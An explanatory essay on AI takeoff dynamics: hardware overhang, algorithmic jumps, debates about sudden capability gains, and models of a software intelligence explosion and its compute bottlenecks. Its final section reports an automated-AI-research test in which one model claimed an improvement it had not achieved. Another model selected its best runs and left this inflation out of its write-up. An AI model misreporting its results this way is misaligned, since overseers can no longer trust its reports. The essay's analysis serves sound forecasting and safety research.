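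Extra hardware helps far more once someone has found the right algorithm. A millionfold increase in computing power lets a brute-force search for the shortest route handle four more cities, while an approximate method whose running time is proportional to the number of cities could handle a million times as many.

### Faster, more numerous or better thinkers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that achieve far more together than any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking.

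More hardware could run more copies of an AI system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, the same budget will pay for about a million times as much of that work in ten years. Copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can.

Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, but Genewein and colleagues think a large organisation of copies might be more intelligent than a single copy. They leave open how much identical models can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from their members' different skills. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which limits what they gain by checking each other.

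The best-known argument that speed isn't enough is in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He calls a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed.

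The argument is convincing for dogs because we already know that they don't discover algebra, however long they live. A dog's curve on that task is flat. A chess program that always looks exactly four plies ahead also has a flat curve. Repeated attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

Stockfish is different because it uses extra time to search further, so it plays better moves on a faster processor. For an algorithm like this, extra speed improves the quality of the output whenever the program has time to use it. Applying the dog argument to such an algorithm begs the question, because it assumes that the curve has flattened, which is what we want to find out.

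On some problems, people are more like Stockfish than like the four-ply program. A mathematician can prove things in a year that they couldn't prove in an afternoon. A human-level AI system running a million times as fast as a person might therefore make discoveries that no person has made, even though Vinge would call it only weakly superhuman.

The same system can resemble the dog on one task and Stockfish on another. In the AI Security Institute's tests, larger token budgets kept helping language models with computer security but not with medical conversations. So we have to measure the benefit of longer thinking for each kind of task, and even then the trend may change with still more thinking, as it did in Pearl's board-splitting game.

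### A bigger mind of the same design

Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Rewiring would amount to a new algorithm. But one could also use the extra hardware to build a larger mind of the same design.

AI developers routinely use more compute in place of new algorithmic insight. Meta's four original LLaMA models shared a recipe, and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The larger models are better at the tasks, so the added compute improved quality.

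This slope gives a rough idea of how much a developer could gain just by spending more on compute. The table starts from Grok 4's training compute and again assumes that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. The last column compares the gain with the recent trend of 14 points a year.

| Training compute | Cost | Gain on the index | Equivalent progress at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | $5 billion | 12 points | 10 months |
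| 100 times | $50 billion | 24 points | 21 months |
| 1,000 times | $500 billion | 36 points | 31 months |
| 10,000 times | $5 trillion | 48 points | 41 months |

A hundredfold increase in compute could make a big difference, since a gain of 24 points is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. But each further gain of that size costs a hundred times as much as the last. A developer who spent $5 trillion using the old algorithms would be about three and a half years ahead of the trend, and competitors with better algorithms could catch up for much less.

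The estimate is very uncertain. The LLaMA models used about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and the slope may have changed since then. Newer models also depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which may scale differently.

Data could be a tighter limit than money. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times as much training text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers may be able to replace it with data from simulations or model-generated text, but training today's systems on their own output can make them worse. Avoiding this would take new methods, which a developer with only a hardware budget wouldn't have.

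## When would a new algorithm cause a sudden jump in capability?

A developer who only buys more hardware moves along a known curve of performance against compute, so competitors can roughly predict the result. A better algorithm can raise performance on hardware that is already installed, and the rise then takes only as long as installing the new program or training a new model. The hardware that a newly found algorithm could use at once is called the hardware overhang. The size of the jump depends on the old curve, the new curve and the size of the overhang.

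### Calculating the size of a jump

Suppose a new algorithm needs $m$ times less compute for every level of performance and the old one gains $s$ points with each doubling of compute. The jump is then

$$J = s \log_2 m$$

Stockfish 8 gained about 52 Elo points per doubling of compute over the range that Hippke first measured. If a programmer made it 100 times as efficient, which is equivalent to 6.64 doublings, its rating would rise by about 345 points, and it would score about 88% against the old version on the same machine. This calculation doesn't depend on the amount of hardware, so the jump would be the same on a laptop and a supercomputer.

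That holds only while the curve is straight, and Stockfish 8's curve flattens. By Hippke's later measurements, a 100-fold gain would add about 1,170 points on a machine that searches 4,300 positions per move, but only about 360 on one that searches 175,000. When extra compute has diminishing returns, the same gain produces a smaller jump on a machine with more hardware.

The opposite happens if the new algorithm has a steeper curve. Let the two curves cross at compute $C^*$, where both algorithms perform at level $a$:

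$$p_{\text{old}} = a + s_1 \log_2 \frac{C}{C^*} \qquad p_{\text{new}} = a + s_2 \log_2 \frac{C}{C^*}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the jump for a developer who has compute $C$ when the new algorithm appears:

$$J = (s_2 - s_1)\log_2 \frac{C}{C^*}$$

The invented chess programs A and B cross at one second per move. A gains about 30 points per doubling and B about 90, so the jump grows by 60 points with every doubling of the hardware that is waiting:

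| Time per move when someone discovers B | Immediate jump |
|---|---|
| 1 second | none |
| 10 seconds | 200 points |
| 100 seconds | 400 points |
| 1,000 seconds | 600 points |

If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, each year programmers fail to find B adds about 35 points to the eventual jump. If they had known about B all along, they would have switched at one second per move, where the two programs are equally strong. Ratings would then have started rising three times as fast, without a jump.

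The arrival of reasoning models looks more like this kind of bend. Epoch AI fitted several trends to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted held-out results. It found strong evidence that three of the four measures had accelerated, and it attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

Researchers also seem to have found the transformer fairly close to the point where it became useful. Most of the compute savings that Gundlach and colleagues estimate appeared only as compute budgets grew. If nobody had found the transformer by 2026, as in Forethought's hypothetical, its discovery would bring a thousandfold saving all at once. LLaMA models gain 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute. If the index follows training loss, LSTMs would gain only about 8.6, because their loss falls more slowly with compute. A thousandfold saving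 would then raise the score by about 26 points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate.

### An overhang without a jump

A new algorithm can cause a sudden jump only if existing hardware is already fast enough to exploit it and most of the improvement comes in one step. Chess had this kind of hardware overhang for years. By Hippke's revised estimate, ordinary PCs were fast enough to match Kasparov about nine years before the software was good enough. But programmers made many separate improvements to the software, so most of the benefit arrived gradually and chess ratings didn't leap.

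Existing computers can also run many copies of a new program, but this causes a sudden jump only if the program is much better than existing ones. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts review of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), compares this with releasing a new audio player. People can copy the player onto millions of machines within days, but those machines already have one that is only slightly worse, so the world's ability to play music barely changes.

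### Would developers already be using the hardware?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the speed of progress as the effort and skill applied to improving a system, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. Developers might lack only one key insight, so that performance leaps when somebody finds it. If that happens late, there may also be enough hardware to run the finished system very fast or in many copies. And a human-level system that reads quickly could learn a great deal from the internet in a short time.

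Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, doubted that these resources would still be unused. A system that reads so fast would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. If hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, a project would probably be using a lot of it long before its software was good.

AI companies have since behaved much as Grace expected. They trained language models on a large part of the web while those models were still poor at reasoning, and they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute for a single model.

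In response to the objection, another member of the group suggested that the new algorithm might be the first that can use the resource at all, as it would be if weaker systems couldn't read. But the same person saw that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read would arrive suddenly.

A new algorithm can cause a larger jump if it also makes extra compute worth buying. Suppose the owner of program A allows it 10 seconds per move rather than 1,000, because the hundredfold increase in compute would add only 200 points. Then someone discovers B, which is 200 points stronger than A at 10 seconds. The owner gains those points without using any more hardware. The extra compute is now worth buying too, because it adds 600 points to B, making the total jump 800 points.

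Grace's objection applies to the 600 points. If A had made good use of the extra compute, the owner would already have bought it. The objection doesn't apply to the 200 points, because the owner can switch hardware already running A to B. A data centre whose chips are all in use is therefore still an overhang for a better algorithm.

Bostrom also imagines a system that can solve problems with specialised tricks or with general reasoning, and uses whichever works better. Its general reasoning might improve for years without affecting the results. Once general reasoning overtakes the tricks, the results start improving faster, which would surprise anyone who had watched only the results. But performance doesn't jump at that point, because the two methods are equally good when one overtakes the other.

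### Do important ideas arrive in weak versions?

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether the key step could be sudden. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system would already be worth a lot of money, so companies would invest heavily and find the easy improvements. In this view, large leaps mostly happen where few people have been working. AlphaGo was a leap because DeepMind put a large team on computer Go, a field that individual programmers had led until then, and Christiano thinks even that leap was equal to only a few years of progress. It would be much harder to leap past an industry that had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

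Yudkowsky replied that a design with 95% of the right ideas may produce far less than 95% of the results. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane didn't fly 80% as well as it did. Nuclear reactors are a more extreme example, because a difference of 0.2% in how many new neutrons each neutron produces can decide whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new neutrons on average, only about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 each original neutron has become about 22,000.

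Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have made no progress toward space travel. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems and would add general reasoning as soon as it helped at all, while it was still weak. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced very general abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

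The human case is good evidence that small changes in design can have large effects. It is weaker evidence about timing, because AI developers may build many useful systems before they find such a change. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that there will be weaker versions, but there is disagreement over whether they will come years earlier and earn money, or only hours earlier and have no practical importance.

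Thresholds can also make steady progress look sudden. One commenter on the debate described an old algorithm that guarantees a result at least 87% as good as the best possible and a new one that guarantees 92%. To somebody who needs 90%, the new algorithm seems incomparably better. The commenter guessed that about a tenth of the progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps.

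AI Impacts offers an economic reason to expect few jumps in value for money, even where there are thresholds. Suppose guns become a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make a gun that reaches that speed. Bullet speed may jump, but the buyer pays so much more that value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but it is less clear that explosive power per dollar did. This argument works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, so it doesn't apply to unexpected insights.

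Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would settle their disagreement. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years. His view was compatible with almost anything happening before the final jump, which made it hard to test beforehand.

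### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a very large jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually replace them with a learning algorithm more like the brain's. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers haven't yet discovered.

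Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which costs $20,000 if a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. Grok 4's training used 25,000 times as much, so if Byrnes is right, the overhang is already enormous.

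Byrnes also expects very little research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over at most about two calendar years. LLMs became useful early because they imitate what people have written. The new kind of system would have to reach human-level understanding by itself, as AlphaZero did in board games, and a method that can get that far can probably keep improving. A slow transition would require some obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes can't think of one.

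Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions are seldom overlooked for long, but cites wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when Byrnes was writing, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs are hard to find but look simple afterwards, and Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence could be like that. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search only in the way other research software does.

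The history of LLMs gives Byrnes's view some support. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that, compared with a transformer with well-chosen settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of ten. If researchers get close to a new paradigm's limit soon after finding it, its full strength should appear quickly.

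But the post's example is also consistent with slower progress. Seven years after GPT-2, Karpathy's small model Nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost about 600 times less to train. Byrnes suggests that this might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. Without the hardware, the improvement is a hundredfold over seven years. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on training data in the same way, and removing the data factor too would leave 12.5. He doesn't treat the comparison as strong evidence either way.

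In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects early versions of a new paradigm to be inefficient and to need a big cluster. He expects that someone with far more hardware would train a system that can automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the early versions with LLMs, which would make the change more gradual.

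According to another comment, a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation. An algorithm that learned a thousand times less efficiently than a person would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. The largest developers could therefore reach human level with a crude version of the algorithm. Their hardware would let them get there sooner, but it would also use up much of the overhang before anyone had perfected the algorithm. If efficiency then improved threefold per year, closing the remaining thousandfold gap would take more than six years. Byrnes expects it to go much faster, because once researchers understand the brain in outline, 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details.

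Greenblatt also questions how quickly extra compute would take a system through the human range. Suppose a skilled person is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system is 7.5 above it. AlphaZero-style Go programs gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute, but Greenblatt expects AI systems in general to gain about 1.2 around the time they match the best people. At that rate, closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

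If the first working version needed as little compute as Byrnes estimates, existing hardware would provide a 25,000-fold overhang. Even with Greenblatt's slope, that would be enough for 5.3 of the 5.5 standard deviations. Their disagreement therefore depends more on how efficient the first version would be than on the slope.

A third argument in the comments is that evolution can keep an innovation only if it is useful when it appears, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that each help by themselves. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build something moderately intelligent, and spend years finding the rest. Another commenter objected that engineers may not find the parts in evolution's order. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until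 the last piece is in place.

The hardware also has to suit the algorithm. One commenter argued that the brain relies on huge numbers of long-distance connections, and that graphics chips are much worse at moving data than at arithmetic. If a brain-like algorithm needs that kind of communication, existing data centres may provide a much smaller overhang than their FLOP count suggests.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the pure form of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about 10% to a broader possibility, that before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden advance will bring at least two years' worth of ordinary progress. These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt says the 3% is not very stable.

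### How rare have sudden jumps been?

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump. It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years on measures that people naturally care about, and it knew of several other probable cases, but its search was unfinished. Its examples include nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

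AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on the Swedish list at the end of each year. Between 1984 and 2018, it finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable jump was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The Swedish testers had also just introduced a faster computer with eight times the memory, and the average program gained 120 points. Two other rating lists recorded large jumps without changing their hardware, so the new program probably accounts for part of the rise. AI Impacts' review of the arguments dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at slightly more than five years, so its size depends on how one draws the earlier trend.

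Chess alone can't establish that large jumps are very rare. If such a jump had an 8% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 34 years. The wider record is stronger evidence, but we can't turn "about five" into a probability without knowing how many technologies the researchers examined and how many years of history they covered. People who look for jumps also tend to start with technologies where they have already heard of one.

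The ten-year threshold is a more serious limitation, because AI is progressing so fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 140 points, whereas only 78 points separate the smallest original LLaMA model from Claude Fable 5.2. Greenblatt equates two years of recent progress with about a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by about 10¹³. A two-year jump would be 28 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 but far too small to count as a large discontinuity.

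AI Impacts also leaves out cases where a measure starts from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand. Byrnes's new paradigm might look like one of these, since it would go from doing nothing useful to doing almost everything. But AI Impacts argues that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It knows of no clear counterexample, though it says it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

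AI Impacts found no good reason to expect a large jump near AGI in the arguments it reviewed, but it considers the question open. Large jumps are rare, even though society has made many simple inventions. AI Impacts would find the argument for a single key algorithm compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to tend to cause jumps.

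## Can an AI system use its hardware to find better algorithms?

The owner of a very large computer could run AI systems that do AI research, and use their discoveries to improve those same systems. If the improved systems need less compute, the computer can run more of them, and they find the next improvement sooner. A developer with plenty of money but no ideas for better algorithms could then get them by buying compute. AIXItl also uses compute to find better algorithms, but it tries every short program, whereas AI systems doing research would choose which ideas to test.

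The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this explosion may not happen, because ideas may get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers' output grows.

### A loop of papers and researchers

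Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their simplest example, a fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas have been used. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes one and a half times as many.

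| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers doubles with each doubling in efficiency, it grows as fast as the workforce and progress keeps a steady pace. If it triples, progress slows down. If it rises by only half, progress speeds up, and the months in the last column never total more than 8, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months. Physical limits would stop it before then, but nobody knows how far away they are.

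Eth and Davidson describe the difficulty of research with a single number, $r$. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. If $S$ is the efficiency of the software and $R$ is the total effort, then, in suitable units, $S = R^r$. The researchers run on the software, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $S$. The growth rate of the software is therefore

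$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,S^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

When $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. When $r$ is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. In the example, tripling the papers corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.63, and raising them by half corresponds to about 1.7.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

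| $r$ | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 10 months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 2.4 months |

Progress can be fast for a while even if it later slows. Eth and Davidson think a roughly 30-fold improvement in a year would be somewhat similar to the current pace of progress, which includes gains from new hardware.

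The first doubling could be that quick because the workforce would be large from the start. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company able to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same hardware, and that the number would grow to many millions within a few years. But the first systems to match expert researchers may take thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

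### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the effort to improve them has grown. Eth and Davidson use estimates from Epoch AI for five fields:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| SAT solving | 3.5 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
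| Chess | 0.8 |

Epoch AI considers computer vision the most relevant field to modern AI, but its estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which doesn't account for changes in their skill or in how much hardware they had.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. Better training combines with improvements made after training and faster ways of running the model, which might double $r$. New abilities, which measures of efficiency leave out, might double it again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. But hardware was growing throughout the period of the data, so researchers could try ideas on bigger machines every year and pick the easy improvements at each new scale. They therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

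At a value of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2, each takes about 30% less time than the last. So we can't tell from the data whether the loop would speed up or slow down. The adjustments for new abilities and fixed hardware are guesses, and they are as large as the gap between most of the measured values and 1.

A new model can also take months to train, which might slow the loop whatever $r$ is. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

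### Experiments need compute too

The loop's assumption that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research may fail, because machine learning research depends on experiments, which run on the same chips as the researchers. If a developer gives a fifth of its chips to AI researchers and the rest to experiments, each researcher has only four times as much compute for experiments as it uses for thinking. With too little compute for experiments, even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

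Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applies it to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The number $\rho$ controls how well thinking can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other can raise $Y$.

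Let $\alpha$ be a half and set compute and thinking to 1 today, so that $Y$ is also 1. If compute stays fixed and $L$ grows without limit, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero when $\rho$ is negative, leaving

$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at −0.2, for example, progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as today. The limit applies however many researchers there are:

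| $\rho$ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times the pace | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Estimates of $\rho$ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson. One well-known study of American manufacturing gives about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, software progress could never exceed about six times its current speed. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so even that pace wouldn't last.

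Davidson doubts that the comparison holds. In the data behind these estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, their median guess was six times.

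Davidson's best argument applies I. J. Good's loop a second time, to the number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow, so neither has to limit the other.

A sceptic might argue that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't make more of those experiments possible. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good argument against the claim that the number of large experiments strictly limits progress. But the largest runs were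 growing over those ten years, so the evidence doesn't show how quickly researchers would find improvements if that growth stopped. The growth could matter a lot if many improvements depend on scale.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because researchers with unlimited thinking could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every piece of code. This view rests on conversations with AI researchers and on judgement, since nobody has tested it. Davidson prefers a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0, and argues that the choice within that range matters little early on. In the table, the two ends of the range give similar results at 10 times the thinking but differ threefold at 1,000 times.

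Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Two of Cunningham's co-authors looked for evidence in the accounts of AI companies instead of factories. They collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek covering parts of 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, the companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

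The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures this response. It is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If $\sigma$ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes and there is no ceiling. The estimate was 2.58.

The economists then replaced raw compute in their model with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies had done little to replace them with extra staff, so the estimate of $\sigma$ dropped to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

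So data from the same companies and years supports either no bottleneck or an almost total one. The economists lean towards the second version, but only slightly, because much of the data is guesswork. For example, they knew the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, and applied it to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

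The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. They may not when two methods' curves cross, as with chess programs A and B. AI researchers with better judgement might learn more from small experiments, so the amount of compute they need depends partly on their skill.

### How much must each improvement speed up research?

Eth and Davidson's simplest example counts researchers and leaves out the possibility that each one gets better. The main model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes it. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves and $C$ the capability of the AI systems. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, which then discover algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage change in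 an output caused by a 1% change in an input. With human labour and compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It can be low or negative if the easy ideas have already been found. The second term is the loop through AI capability, and its two elasticities multiply because the effect passes through both links. The threshold is 1 because the rate of discovery must rise in proportion to $A$ to keep $A$'s percentage growth rate constant.

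Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, and 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%. If 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress fades. If it speeds up discovery by 2%, the total is 1.2, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. An AI system can therefore contribute a lot to its own improvement without making progress accelerate.

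To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration:

1. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.72 (the mathematical constant $e$) adds about 6.5 points to the index.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research, which plays the part of $r$, is about 1.
3. Research effort therefore also has to grow by a factor of 2.72 over those 6.5 points, or about 15% per point.

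Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is equivalent to a 9% gain for each of the 16 points, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the true return was probably lower. They also expect it to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

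The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because the threshold is sensitive to $r$. With $r$ at 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, the threshold would be under 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. With $r$ at 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. It is less sensitive to the slope of the index. Using the LLaMA models' slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute would raise the threshold only from 15% to 19%.

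Even if progress accelerates, it may stop again. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that splits its compute between two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each takes half the compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. They call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. Further gains would be limited until AI could improve the other process too.

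AI research may also produce systems that are very good at tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms requires only the narrow kind. Software could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics while progress on less well-defined work stayed slow, especially if that work required data that optimisation could not supply.

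If better AI also earns more money, its owner can buy more chips. This adds another feedback loop and eases the compute bottleneck, but it takes longer because manufacturers have to build the chips.

### Can AI systems do the research?

These models apply only if AI systems can do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tests this directly. Epoch AI gave two AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently found one, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper describing it or had access to the internet.

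On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it was much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. It also seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores, but Sol didn't mention it in its write-up. A developer with plenty of hardware and no ideas could run the same search thousands of times, but would then need a reliable way to tell real discoveries from lucky results.

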